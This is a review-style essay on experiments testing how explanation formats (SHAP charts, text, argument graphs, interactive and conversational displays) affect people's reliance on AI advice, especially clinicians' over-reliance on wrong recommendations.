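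*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes two experiments from the 1990s. In one, Lerch and others (1997) gave 67 undergraduates advice that supposedly came from an expert system. The advice had a prose explanation, a set of rules or no explanation. The researchers recorded how often the students agreed with the advice and how confident they were in it, but not how well they performed. This design can show which kind of explanation is more persuasive, but not which kind helps people reject bad advice.

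Lamberti and Wallace (1990) studied 90 professional programmers, ranging from novices to experts, who diagnosed faults in hardware and software. Some explanations described the problem, while others gave a procedure for fixing it. The researchers measured speed and accuracy and took account of both the programmers' expertise and the uncertainty of the task. Theories such as cognitive fit and expertise reversal predict that the best format depends on these two factors, but few recent experiments on AI explanations vary both.

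Rules become harder to use when there are more of them. Mueller and colleagues also summarise experiments by Narayanan and others (2018), in which 600 crowd workers used sets of rules to predict, for example, whether a fictional alien would like its meal. The workers were slower and less accurate with longer explanations, and liked those explanations less. A complete set of rules can therefore be a poor explanation of a program even if it describes the program exactly.

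### Advice split by data source

In the opening example, the emergency doctor's system combined an X-ray, blood tests and a breathing rate into one score. It could also show the score it would have given from the X-ray alone and from the other data alone. If those two scores conflicted, the doctor might take this as a warning to look more closely.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this idea on 240 lay people who had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, excluding professional dealers and appraisers. Participants saw 16 advertisements and decided whether each price was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the technical details, and once from both. All participants saw the verdict based on both, and half also saw the two separate verdicts. Within each of these two groups, half saw written reasons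 for the verdicts they were shown.

The combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement contained no information about whether to trust it. Participants responded to it anyway:

| | Correct advice followed | Incorrect advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sources agreed, combined verdict only | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Sources agreed, separate verdicts shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
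| Sources disagreed, combined verdict only | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Sources disagreed, separate verdicts shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Seeing two matching verdicts made people more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing conflicting verdicts had almost no effect on whether people followed it, so the conflict did not work as a warning.

Written reasons did not correct this. The researchers expected the reasons to make the separate verdicts more useful, but found no significant interaction between written reasons and separate verdicts (p = 0.304). Each text gave reasons only for its own verdict. One might mention the good paintwork and the other the high mileage, but neither would explain why the photographs and the technical details led to different conclusions.

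Agreement with correct advice rose from 67.8% with the plainest display to 77.4% with the fullest, which gave separate verdicts and reasons for each. Agreement with incorrect advice also rose, from 56.2% to 64.6%. The gap between agreement with correct and incorrect advice therefore grew by only about one point, although overall accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%.

The same model produced both separate verdicts, so it could make the same mistake twice. A medical system that used one language model to read both the X-ray and the blood tests would have the same problem. Doctors know from training that a scan and a blood test can conflict, so they may react to the conflict more sensibly than the car buyers did. But agreement between tests is often real evidence in medicine, which could make false agreement from an AI even more convincing. The experiment also held the AI's accuracy constant. If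 a system made more errors when its sources conflicted, a warning about the conflict might be useful.

### Reasons drawn as a graph

The experiments on radiologists, physicians and car buyers all changed the content of the explanation along with its structure. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) kept the content nearly constant. A language model built an *argument map*, which links each statement to the conclusion it supports or opposes. The software presented the map either as a graph with a few words in each box or as text with headings and bullet points. Users could hover over a box in the graph to read the full statement.

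The 204 participants were lay people in the United States, recruited online. Some solved verbal puzzles, such as using a list of a man's movements to work out when he could have visited a park. Others solved visual puzzles, in which they had to complete a pattern of shapes. For each of 15 questions, participants gave an answer, read the AI's reasons, and could then change their answer. For five of the questions, the reasons supported a wrong answer.

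On the verbal puzzles, the graph reduced over-reliance by 14.4 percentage points compared with text (p = 0.033) and raised participants' accuracy when the advice was wrong by 12.7 points (p = 0.040). The benefit came from the hard questions, where over-reliance fell by 19.9 points. On the visual puzzles, however, the graph lowered accuracy when the advice was wrong by 23.3 points, and participants rejected correct advice 18.6 points more often (both p < 0.001).

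The graph showed the structure of the argument rather than the shapes, so it lacked the advantage a picture might be expected to have in a visual task. In a verbal puzzle, a reader could follow the lines to the step where the logic failed, instead of searching several paragraphs for it. In a visual puzzle, the reader had to turn the words in each box back into shapes and compare them with the original pattern. Larkin and Simon's analysis of diagrams predicts both results.

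Participants were less satisfied with the graph than with text on the verbal puzzles, where it helped, and more satisfied with it on the visual puzzles, where it did harm. On the visual puzzles, they also spent less time per question with the graph (28.2 seconds, versus 36.7 with text), which suggests that the graph made them feel they understood without much checking.

Unlike the text, the graph also had controls for opening and closing branches of the argument, so interactivity may account for part of the difference. With the graph, over-reliance fell more among people who said they enjoy demanding thinking than among others, but under-reliance also rose more.

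Radiologists may not respond as these puzzle-solvers did. Still, reading a scan has more in common with the visual puzzles, so an argument map beside an X-ray could easily be worse than plain sentences. A map might suit a doctor who has to combine a long history, several test results and a list of possible causes. For the visual puzzles, many of Wang and colleagues' participants, including 12 of the 44 who had read only text, wanted the explanation to mark the relevant parts of the picture.

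## Experiments with charts and words for patient records and other tabular data

Many medical predictions are based on tabular data such as age, blood tests and earlier diagnoses, so the explanation cannot highlight parts of an image. Developers usually explain these predictions with a feature chart, sentences, or both. Experiments on these displays have mostly measured how far doctors and nurses shift their judgements towards the AI's advice. Few have tested whether users understand the chart or can recognise bad advice.

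### A SHAP chart with a clinical explanation

In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before an operation reviewed six case descriptions with each of three displays: the AI's result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with the chart and a written clinical explanation. They made a decision before and after seeing the advice, and the order of the displays varied between doctors.

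| | Result only | With SHAP chart | With chart and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, all doctors | about 0.5 | about 0.6 | about 0.7 |
| Weight of advice, senior doctors | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, residents (in training) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Trust score, all doctors | about 26 | about 29 | about 31 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

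The display made the most difference to senior doctors. With the bare result, they moved about a third of the way towards the AI's recommendation. With the fullest display, they moved almost three-quarters of the way, as far as the residents did. The extra material did not seem to burden anyone, since ratings of the system as "unnecessarily complex" were almost identical for all three displays. Doctors also found the system less inconsistent when it came with explanations.

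Trust and reliance did not always rise together. Among doctors in surgical departments, trust, satisfaction and usability scores all increased with the fuller displays, but reliance, measured by weight of advice, hardly changed (0.48, 0.50 and 0.58, p = 0.670). Among emergency doctors, weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.69 and then 0.83. These groups were small, so the difference between departments may be due to chance. Still, a hospital that only surveyed its surgeons' opinions could have overestimated how much their behaviour would change.

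None of these scores measures whether the doctors made good decisions. Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood and the AI recommends four. With weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, she would order 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 units. The fullest display would bring her closest to the right amount if the patient needs four units, but it would cause the largest error if the patient needs two.

The study is therefore good evidence that a clinical explanation makes advice more persuasive, but not that doctors became better at judging it. If every recommendation was sound, the study could not have detected over-reliance. The result also does not show that words work better than charts, because the third display added medical meaning as well as text.

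### More influence without more trust

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, also found that an explanation made advice more influential. They analysed the answers of 28 healthcare workers, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each participant read two patients' medical histories and estimated each patient's chance of soon having a heart attack. The AI then predicted a heart attack for each patient, with an explanation for only one of them, and the participant gave a second estimate.

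The display showed each past diagnosis as a dot. In the explained version, the software coloured the dots that had influenced the prediction, added dots for absent conditions that would have changed it, and summarised the reasons in writing. The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0 without it (p = 0.002). A nurse who began at 40% and gave the advice a weight of 0.31 would end at about 59%.

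Yet neither the participants' stated trust in the system (p = 0.881) nor the change in their confidence (p = 0.869) differed detectably between the two versions. Many were dissatisfied with the explanation that had influenced them. One doctor had expected it to make the decision easier but found that the screen held too much information and took a long time to interpret.

Panigutti and colleagues chose only patients for whom the AI was right, so greater influence always counted as an improvement. They acknowledge that they did not test wrong advice. The AI gave a yes-or-no prediction, which they treated as advice of 100%. A weight of 1 would therefore mean complete certainty, which a medical history alone would rarely justify.

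A smaller problem is that their formula ignores the direction of the change. A nurse who reacted against the advice by lowering her estimate from 40% to 20% would receive a weight of 0.33, as if she had partly followed it. This probably does not explain the whole effect, but it means the score measures how much people changed their minds, not strictly how much they agreed with the AI.

### Explanations that did not change prescriptions

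Two experiments on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, found no such increase. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but often disagree about how much of each to give. Both experiments used the AI Clinician, a model that learned from past intensive care patients' records which treatments seemed to improve survival.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe two treatments for 16 patients each. Depending on the patient, the doctor saw no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's recommended doses, or those doses with a simple display of which inputs mattered most.

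The researchers compared the doses doctors gave with AI advice to those doctors gave the same patients without it. Plain advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 mL per hour, and explained advice shifted it by 85 mL per hour. For vasopressors, the shift was the same with and without the explanation. These figures count shifts in either direction, so they measure the advice's influence on the dose, not exact agreement with the AI.

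Doctors spent 79 seconds on each case with plain advice and 83 seconds with explained advice. The difference was not significant, so they may not have studied the explanation for long. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that doctors facing many demanding decisions may have quickly settled on a rule for using or ignoring it. The recommended dose alone may also have persuaded most of the doctors who were open to persuasion, leaving little for an explanation to add. Some participants said the listed inputs did not seem physiologically plausible.

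The doctors in this experiment also rated the usefulness of the explanations, giving them about 2 out of 5 on average. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the AI's dose advice when it came with an explanation.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed 24 intensive care clinicians who thought aloud while treating four patients. The clinicians had no AI for the first patient. For the second, the AI gave its recommendation in words. For the third, it added a SHAP chart to the words. For the fourth, a bar chart ranked five possible treatments and used colour to show how often past clinicians had chosen each one. The researchers picked cases in which the AI disagreed with what clinicians usually did.

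Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with words alone (p = 0.018), and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positive (p < 0.001). But they chose the AI's recommended treatment about 42% of the time with every display. Clinicians who had not seen the advice chose it 33% of the time, a difference of only about two of the 24 decisions made with each display.

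Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity with the system could explain some of the improvement in ratings. The ranked treatments also made cases seem harder than they did without AI (by 1.08 points, p = 0.003). This is not necessarily bad, because a clinician who notices a real difficulty may think more carefully.

Several differences may account for why explanations increased reliance in the first two studies but not in these. In the study by Panigutti and colleagues, advice without an explanation had a median weight of zero, so an explanation had plenty of room to increase its influence, whereas in the prescribing experiment, advice alone had already shifted doses. In the blood study, acceptance was highest with an interpretation in medical terms, which neither sepsis experiment offered in the same form. The studies also measured influence differently, so their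 results may conflict less than they seem to.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

Agreement rates did not capture much of what the clinicians in the think-aloud study were doing. Sivaraman and colleagues found that seven ignored the AI throughout, three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two always accepted at least part of each recommendation. The largest group, 12 clinicians, often took some parts of a recommendation and changed others, which the researchers call *negotiation*.

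These 12 clinicians made 36 decisions with AI, and in 14 of them they followed the advice on either fluids or vasopressors but not both. Some accepted the treatment but questioned the dose, and some wanted to give fluids first and add a vasopressor an hour or two later if the patient did not respond. A strict measure of agreement would count that plan as a rejection, even though the patient might eventually receive everything the AI recommended.

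Clinicians who negotiated also made more use of the charts as evidence. One had intended to restart vasopressors, but chose fluids after seeing that few past clinicians had restarted the drugs. Nobody can say whether this change improved the decision, because the best treatment for an individual patient with sepsis is usually unknown. Other clinicians worried that showing what most clinicians do could spread common mistakes.

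Another clinician rejected the advice because the SHAP chart did not show why a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, should favour fluids over vasopressors. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and then recommends a treatment for each group. The objection was fair, because the chart showed which measurements placed the patient in her group but not why the treatment suited that group. The researchers had also calculated the SHAP values for a separate model, which they had trained to predict group membership.

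### Advice with a known right answer

Researchers can study over-reliance even when there is no single correct dose, because some doses are clearly dangerous. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) describes a physical simulation in which physicians received both safe and unsafe AI recommendations for fluids and vasopressors. They changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion. Physicians who missed more unsafe recommendations tended to start with doses further from the group's average, but the correlation was not significant, so an unusual first prescription did not reliably indicate that a physician would accept dangerous advice.

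*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) compared clinicians' insulin doses with those of an expert panel. Four junior and four senior clinicians chose doses for 40 patients without AI, with a recommended dose, and with a recommended dose and an explanation. A decision counted as accurate if it changed the dose in the same direction as the panel's decision and was within 20% of the panel's dose. Accuracy improved slightly but not significantly. With so few clinicians, the study could easily have missed a useful benefit.

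*How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2023) paired correct and incorrect recommendations from a clinical system with local, example-based, counterfactual and global explanations. Here a local explanation gives the reasons for the prediction for one patient, and a global one shows how the system weighs its inputs across all patients.

Users found two of the explanation types easier to understand than the others. The types differ in the information they give, and each could appear as a picture or as text, so these ratings of perceived understanding concern content more than format. The researchers also warn that explanations in general can lead to over-reliance.

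### The same reasons as a chart and as text

Rago, Pálfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, came closer to isolating format, using QCancer, a tool that estimates cancer risk from symptoms and risk factors. In an earlier experiment that they summarise, the tool's advice changed British general practitioners' inclination to refer a patient 26% of the time, but reversed the decision only 3% of the time. In a follow-up, Pálfi and others added a chart of how much each input contributed, and found no improvement in the doctors' trust or use of the advice. The researchers wondered whether the chart was hard for the doctors to understand.

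Rago and colleagues tested 94 members of the public and 69 British medical students, using fictitious patients who might have stomach or gullet cancer. They compared SHAP with a simpler method called Occlusion-1, which resets one input at a time to a healthy baseline patient's value and records how much the predicted risk changes. For example, a sentence could state that a patient's age raised the risk by 28.7% compared with an age of 40.

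Occlusion-1 and SHAP can give very different numbers. For a 65-year-old heavy smoker with a predicted risk of 31.9%, Occlusion-1 assigned 30.8 percentage points to difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to age and 22.1 to indigestion. With three smaller effects, these add up to 108 points, more than three times her total risk. This can happen because the model combines the inputs, so removing any one of several important factors may eliminate much of the risk. SHAP avoids this double counting by dividing the total among the inputs, but its values are harder to describe accurately in a sentence.

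Each participant saw the SHAP chart for two patients and an Occlusion-1 explanation for two others. Half saw Occlusion-1 as a chart and half as text. Participants rated how well they understood each explanation from 0 to 10, then chose one of four definitions of its percentages. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The percentages in the last two rows below are converted from the odds the researchers reported.

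| | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding, SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Self-rated understanding, Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Self-rated understanding, Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |
| Correct definition, SHAP chart | about 32% | about 24% |
| Correct definition, Occlusion-1 chart or text | about 24% | about 39% |

Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than content, because only text clearly outperformed the SHAP chart on self-rated understanding. This conclusion is reasonable for the public, who rated Occlusion-1 text 1.06 points higher than the Occlusion-1 chart (p = 0.030).

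The medical students' ratings do not support the same conclusion. In the direct comparison, they rated text 0.09 points lower than the chart, with a confidence interval from 0.97 points lower to 0.79 higher. They rated Occlusion-1 text 0.67 points higher than the SHAP chart, and the Occlusion-1 chart 0.51 points higher. Only the difference for text was significant, but the two are similar in size. Occlusion-1's simpler calculation may have mattered more to this group than the use of text.

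Trust ratings were also inconsistent. The public trusted Occlusion-1 text more than the SHAP chart, while the students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart. Neither group's trust differed significantly between the chart and text versions of Occlusion-1.

### Feeling that one understands

Participants' scores on the definitions test were much lower than their ratings of their own understanding. Only the medical students did reliably better than guessing, and only with Occlusion-1. They rated their understanding of the SHAP chart at over 6 out of 10 but chose its correct definition about as often as they would have by guessing. Neither the public nor the students were significantly better at recognising one method's definition than the other's.

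The test was probably too harsh. One answer marked wrong described a feature's percentage as the portion of the predicted risk associated with that feature. This is a fair rough description of a SHAP value, so someone who chose it might have understood the chart well enough to use it. The intended answer for SHAP was a long sentence about different combinations of values, and many readers would struggle to recognise it as correct.

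Participants could also find information in the display without knowing exactly what it meant. When the researchers asked which feature mattered most, 72% of the public and 86% of the students answered correctly for at least three of their four patients. Larkin and Simon would expect a diagram to help readers find the longest bar, but readers can do this without understanding how the software calculated its length.

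Rago and colleagues combined chart and text when they scored the definitions for Occlusion-1. So their experiment shows how format affected people's feeling of understanding, but not whether text or a chart improved measured understanding. The medical students in the study are also an imperfect substitute for doctors. Their average age was 22, and 97% had never used a medical AI tool.

Preference and measured understanding differed more clearly in an earlier study of visual and textual explanations by Szymanski and others (2021), which took users' expertise into account. According to Rago and colleagues' summary, lay users preferred the visual explanations but misinterpreted them more often than the textual ones. A designer relying on self-ratings would therefore have chosen the format that lay users understood less well. The same may not be true of professionals, who may have more practice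 with charts.

Professionals can find SHAP charts confusing too. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* (Antoniadi, Galvin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed staff at an Irish clinic for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The tool estimated whether a patient had a low quality of life from three inputs, and showed their effects as coloured segments pushing in opposite directions along a single line. Only eight of the 28 staff responded, and their answers suggested some uncertainty about how to understand and justify the explanation.

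One respondent suggested a short narrative about how each input affected the result. The researchers replaced the line with an ordinary bar chart, described each bar in words, and changed phrases such as "increasing the probability" to statements about risk. They also added a button that opened a second chart showing how the model weighed its inputs in general. The changes are sensible, but the survey covered only the original display and asked for opinions, so it does not show that the new version was easier to understand.

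A more recent study, *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026), tested clinicians' understanding directly. Fifteen nurses and 15 other clinicians each completed eight structured assessments of SHAP values for a sepsis test authorised by American regulators. As the title indicates, the study concluded that the values made the tool easier to interpret. The researchers also asked the clinicians how useful they found the values. Understanding a value doesn't necessarily make it useful, since a nurse may correctly read a bar for blood pressure but have no use for it, particularly if she has already taken the patient's blood pressure.

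## Experiments on interactive, on-demand and layered explanations

A static display shows the same reasons to every user, whatever they already know, so designers often propose giving users some control over what they see. This can mean four different things:

- *Layers*: the display opens with a short reason and keeps the detail underneath.
- *Explanation on request*: the user sees no explanation until he asks for one.
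- *Changeable inputs*: the user can alter a value, such as age, and see what the model would then predict.
- *Dialogue*: the user asks questions and the system answers in sentences.

Interactive, on-demand and layered explanations are separate features, and a product can have any one without the others. For example, a chat assistant might give only long answers, and a layered display might not let users change an input. Experiments often vary several of these features at once, which makes it hard to tell which one affected the users.

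### One patient in three layers

Suppose that the 71-year-old woman in the emergency department has a breathing rate of 18 breaths a minute, which is normal, but somebody has typed 38 into her record. A layered display might show her doctor the following:

1. "High risk, 80%, mainly because of fast breathing and a shadow in the right lung."
2. A heat map and a feature chart. The chart gives her breathing rate as 38 and shows that it added 20 points, while healthy kidneys took away 5.
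3. Every reading behind the chart, with its time. The four breathing rates are 18, 19, 38 and 18, and the model used the third.

A doctor who reads only the first layer has no reason to doubt the score, because fast breathing and a shadow fit pneumonia well. He also misses any evidence that lowered the risk, because that layer gives only the main reasons the risk is high. In the second layer he might notice that 38 is too high for a woman who is talking comfortably, but the mistake is obvious only in the third.

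If he could change the inputs, he could replace 38 with 18 and perhaps see the risk fall to 45%. If he could ask questions, he could find out when the staff took the reading. But he would do either only if he already suspected something was wrong.

### Changing the inputs

Experimenting with a model can teach people how it behaves. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment by Cheng and others (2019) with 199 crowd workers and an algorithm that predicted graduate admissions. Participants understood the algorithm better with interactive displays than with static ones.

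*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested whether interactive displays also improve decisions. In two tasks, crowd workers predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release or reoffend. In the third, they guessed someone's profession from a short biography. Each task had 1,296 workers. The static display used colour to show which inputs pushed the prediction each way. The interactive one added the model's numerical weights and let users change a defendant's details or delete words from a biography.

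The interactive display did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce over-reliance compared with the static one in any of the three tasks. But in both defendant tasks, more participants found the AI's help useful with the interactive display. Participants with interactive displays took 12 minutes and the others took 7, although the second figure includes people who had no help from the AI.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether people would catch more mistakes on cases unlike those the model had learned from. They trained the two defendant models only on people in their mid-twenties or older, then tested them on younger defendants as well. Accuracy fell from 68% to 55% on the younger defendants in one data set and from about 66% to 56% in the other. Participants agreed with fewer of the wrong predictions about younger defendants, but this may not mean they spotted more errors. In the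 first data set, the guesses of participants who never saw the predictions also matched fewer of the wrong ones, so people's own guesses about young defendants may simply have differed more from the model's. The interactive display gave no detectable advantage on familiar or unfamiliar cases.

Interactive displays may also have drawn attention to the wrong inputs. When Liu and colleagues asked which inputs had most influenced participants' decisions, those who had used interactive displays were more likely to name age and type of offence in one data set, and race and sex in the other. In the first data set, they were less likely to name prior convictions, one of the three inputs most closely related to the outcome. The researchers suggest that people may use the controls to confirm what they already believe.

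In an earlier pilot with 15 students, some ignored the controls and others played with them at length. One student said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

### Correcting what the AI saw

A display can make the user's job clearer by limiting what he can change. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied a model that works in two steps. To tell two species of sparrow apart, it first decides whether a photograph shows each of six features, such as a striped chest or a white throat. It then adds up their weights:

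score for one species = baseline + weight₁ × feature₁ + … + weight₆ × feature₆

A feature counts as 1 if the model detected it and 0 if it did not. If the model misses the stripes, a user can change that feature to 1 and the model recalculates its answer. The second step uses only the six features, so a list of them is faithful to that step by design. A user can also check each feature against the photograph, and Fok and Weld think an explanation must allow this kind of checking to improve a decision.

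After exclusions, the researchers had data from 342 lay people who classified sparrows and 363 who decided whether emails were fraudulent. The emails had vaguer features, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". Each participant judged ten items, and those with AI support saw eight correct predictions and two wrong ones.

| Display | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
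| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| AI's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and fixed features | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable features | 83% | 83% |

Both groups who saw the features scored slightly above the AI's 80%, but letting people edit the features added almost nothing. The best evidence of reduced over-reliance came from the group who saw fixed features. When the AI was wrong about an email, they were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the AI's answer (p = 0.047).

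Bogani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the interactive part is particularly valuable. About a third of the people who could edit the features never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly better than with the AI's answer alone (p = 0.049). Participants changed 33% of the features that the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. They were more accurate on photographs where they edited something (88%) than on the others (79%).

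These comparisons cannot separate the effect of editing from differences between people who edited and people who didn't. The 30 people who never edited a sparrow's features must have averaged about 77%. They had seen the same information as the group with fixed features, who averaged 82%, so they were probably less careful or less interested. The researchers doubt that this explains the whole gain, because leaving out the non-editors made no difference in the email task. But being careful may have helped less in that task, because it is hard to judge whether an email has an "operational tone".

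For *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers on displays for health professionals and interviewed 12 clinicians. They warn that blood pressure and heart rate often rise together, so a user who changes only one of these inputs may enter values that no real patient could have. One kidney specialist with 30 years' experience hoped to adjust a patient's drugs and doses and see how the blood pressure would respond. An ordinary predictive model cannot reliably estimate that response, because its predictions, like SHAP bars, do not show cause and effect.

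### Talking to the system

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared dialogue with a display that offered the same explanations under tabs. The 306 participants, recruited online, decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's advice, which was right for seven of the ten.

One group saw only the advice. The others could also see five kinds of explanation: a SHAP chart, a graph of how one input affects predictions in general, the smallest change that would reverse the advice, a path through a decision tree, and a tool for changing the inputs. They received these in one of four ways:

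- The *dashboard* had a tab for each explanation.
- The *guided chat* offered the explanations through buttons and menus.
- The *challenging chat* worked in the same way but also compared the explanations with the three inputs that the participant had named as most important.
- The *free chat* used GPT-4, which answered typed questions and put the explanations into its own words.

In the table, relative AI reliance measures how well people accepted correct advice, and relative self-reliance how well they resisted wrong advice.

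| Display | Time for whole study | Accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 22 minutes | 62% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 34 minutes | 65% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Guided chat | 52 minutes | 67% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Challenging chat | 45 minutes | 64% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Free chat | 62 minutes | 63% | 0.48 | 0.11 |

Every display with explanations made people much more likely to abandon a correct answer when the AI was wrong. This happened significantly more often with the free chat than with the dashboard, and the free chat took almost twice as long. Only the guided chat significantly increased relative AI reliance. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups (p = 0.059).

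The averages also reveal how well people told good advice from bad. In a yes-or-no task where 30% of the advice is wrong:

share of wrong advice followed = (0.3 − accuracy + overall agreement) ÷ 0.6

People with the free chat agreed with the AI 89% of the time, which implies that they followed about (0.3 − 0.63 + 0.89) ÷ 0.6 = 93% of the wrong advice and only about 87% of the correct advice. People who saw the advice alone followed about 70% of the wrong advice and 76% of the correct advice. Each person received only three wrong recommendations, so a few persuasive cases could have made people with the chat follow wrong advice more often than correct advice. But there is no sign that an hour of questions and answers helped people recognise a bad recommendation.

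The paper's tests do not support the claim in its abstract that the chats led to a better understanding of the AI than the dashboard. Ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two rule-based chats. A more objective score compared the inputs that participants said had influenced them with the model's SHAP ranking, and this score was significantly lower with the free chat than with the other displays that included explanations. But the score measures agreement with the model more than understanding of it, because someone who understood the model perfectly and thought it foolish would name different inputs and score low.

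He and colleagues suspect an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. They did not measure the illusion directly, but participants who felt they understood the system, trusted it and found its explanations useful tended to over-rely on it. People who had spent several minutes on an applicant may also have been reluctant to conclude that the advice was useless.

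The comparison between the dashboard and the guided chat is close to a test of format, because both offered the same five explanations. The free chat also added GPT-4's own wording, and the researchers introduced this group after registering their plan for the others. In the chats, participants had to view at least two explanations before moving on. A loan officer with many applicants waiting could skip the explanations, which would save time and might reduce the over-reliance.

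### Asking for advice and thinking first

Buttons that reveal information have worked better when they hide the recommendation as well as the reasons. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 crowd workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but contained less. A simulated AI suggested four substitutes and gave the carbohydrate reduction and similarity of flavour for each.

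Two groups saw the AI's suggestions and explanations immediately, and one of them also saw a note of the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. Three others used *cognitive forcing*, a design that interrupts quick, automatic decisions. One group had to click a button to see the AI's output, another had to choose before seeing it and could then revise the choice, and the third had to wait 30 seconds for it. A sixth group had no AI.

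Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing everything at once, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more, so a hospital could not assume that such a design would protect all its staff equally well.

This comparison nearly holds content constant, because the cognitive forcing groups could see the same explanation as one of the ordinary groups. But it does not show that explanations should be available only on request, because the button also hid the suggestion, and people who never click cannot over-rely on advice they have not seen. A typical layered display shows "High risk, 80%" from the start and hides only the reasons, so a doctor can accept the score without thinking about the case. The main result also combines three designs, so it does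 not establish that a button alone would work.

Asking physicians to make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice has less support. Xu and colleagues found no detectable difference in physicians' final accuracy whether the advice came before or after their own diagnosis.

A system can also try to make users think by asking them questions. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, gave 108 people 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered each question alone, again with the AI's suggestion, and a third time with one of six additions:

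- a written explanation
- a visual explanation
- the AI's confidence alongside the participant's own
- a request for the participant's confidence
- questions from the AI about its suggestion
- a chart of how well the AI and the participant had done so far

Participants' reliance on the AI left plenty of room for improvement. Across all the groups, they kept 109 of 203 correct answers when the AI was wrong (a relative self-reliance of 0.54) and corrected 200 of 481 wrong answers when it was right (a relative AI reliance of 0.42).

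Showing the AI's confidence improved accuracy (p = 0.004), while the AI's questions had no detectable effect (p = 0.302). It is unclear whether written or visual explanations helped. The abstract reports that written explanations improved accuracy, but the detailed results first report a significant improvement for visual explanations (p = 0.018) and then list them among the additions that did not help. The second entry gives the information-load score for written explanations, so "visual" there is probably an error for "written". If so, of the two, only visual explanations improved accuracy.

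Chen and colleagues compared each group of 18 people with its own earlier answers, so a significant change in one group but not in another does not show that the first group's display was better. Engagement increased detectably with the written explanations (p = 0.049) but not with the visual ones (p = 0.776), so the display that increased engagement may not have been the one that improved people's answers.

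### Detail in layers

*Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) recommends layered explanations, based on studies of how people reacted to detail. The program they used estimated how positive or negative a person's writing was. One version showed a single gauge for the whole text, and the other also coloured each word according to its effect on the estimate. The program was not very accurate, with an average error of about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

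A hundred crowd workers tried both versions. They expected the version with coloured words to perform better, but no longer thought so after using it. Their comments suggested that the colours were distracting and conflicted with their simple ideas of how the program worked. After a second study, the researchers used their findings to propose starting with simplified feedback, which would hide possible errors while users formed a rough idea of the system, and giving the detail later. They did not test this proposal in these studies.

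Hiding errors is a strange aim for a system that gives medical advice, even if it makes the system more pleasant to use. A user who sees the program misread common words has good reason to trust it less. A layered display that hides these mistakes could keep the user satisfied but leave them trusting the program too much.

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* cites a study by Nourani and others which suggested that users could form a more accurate picture of how a system works if they saw a general explanation before detailed ones about individual cases. This is some evidence for putting the overview first, but not for hiding the details.

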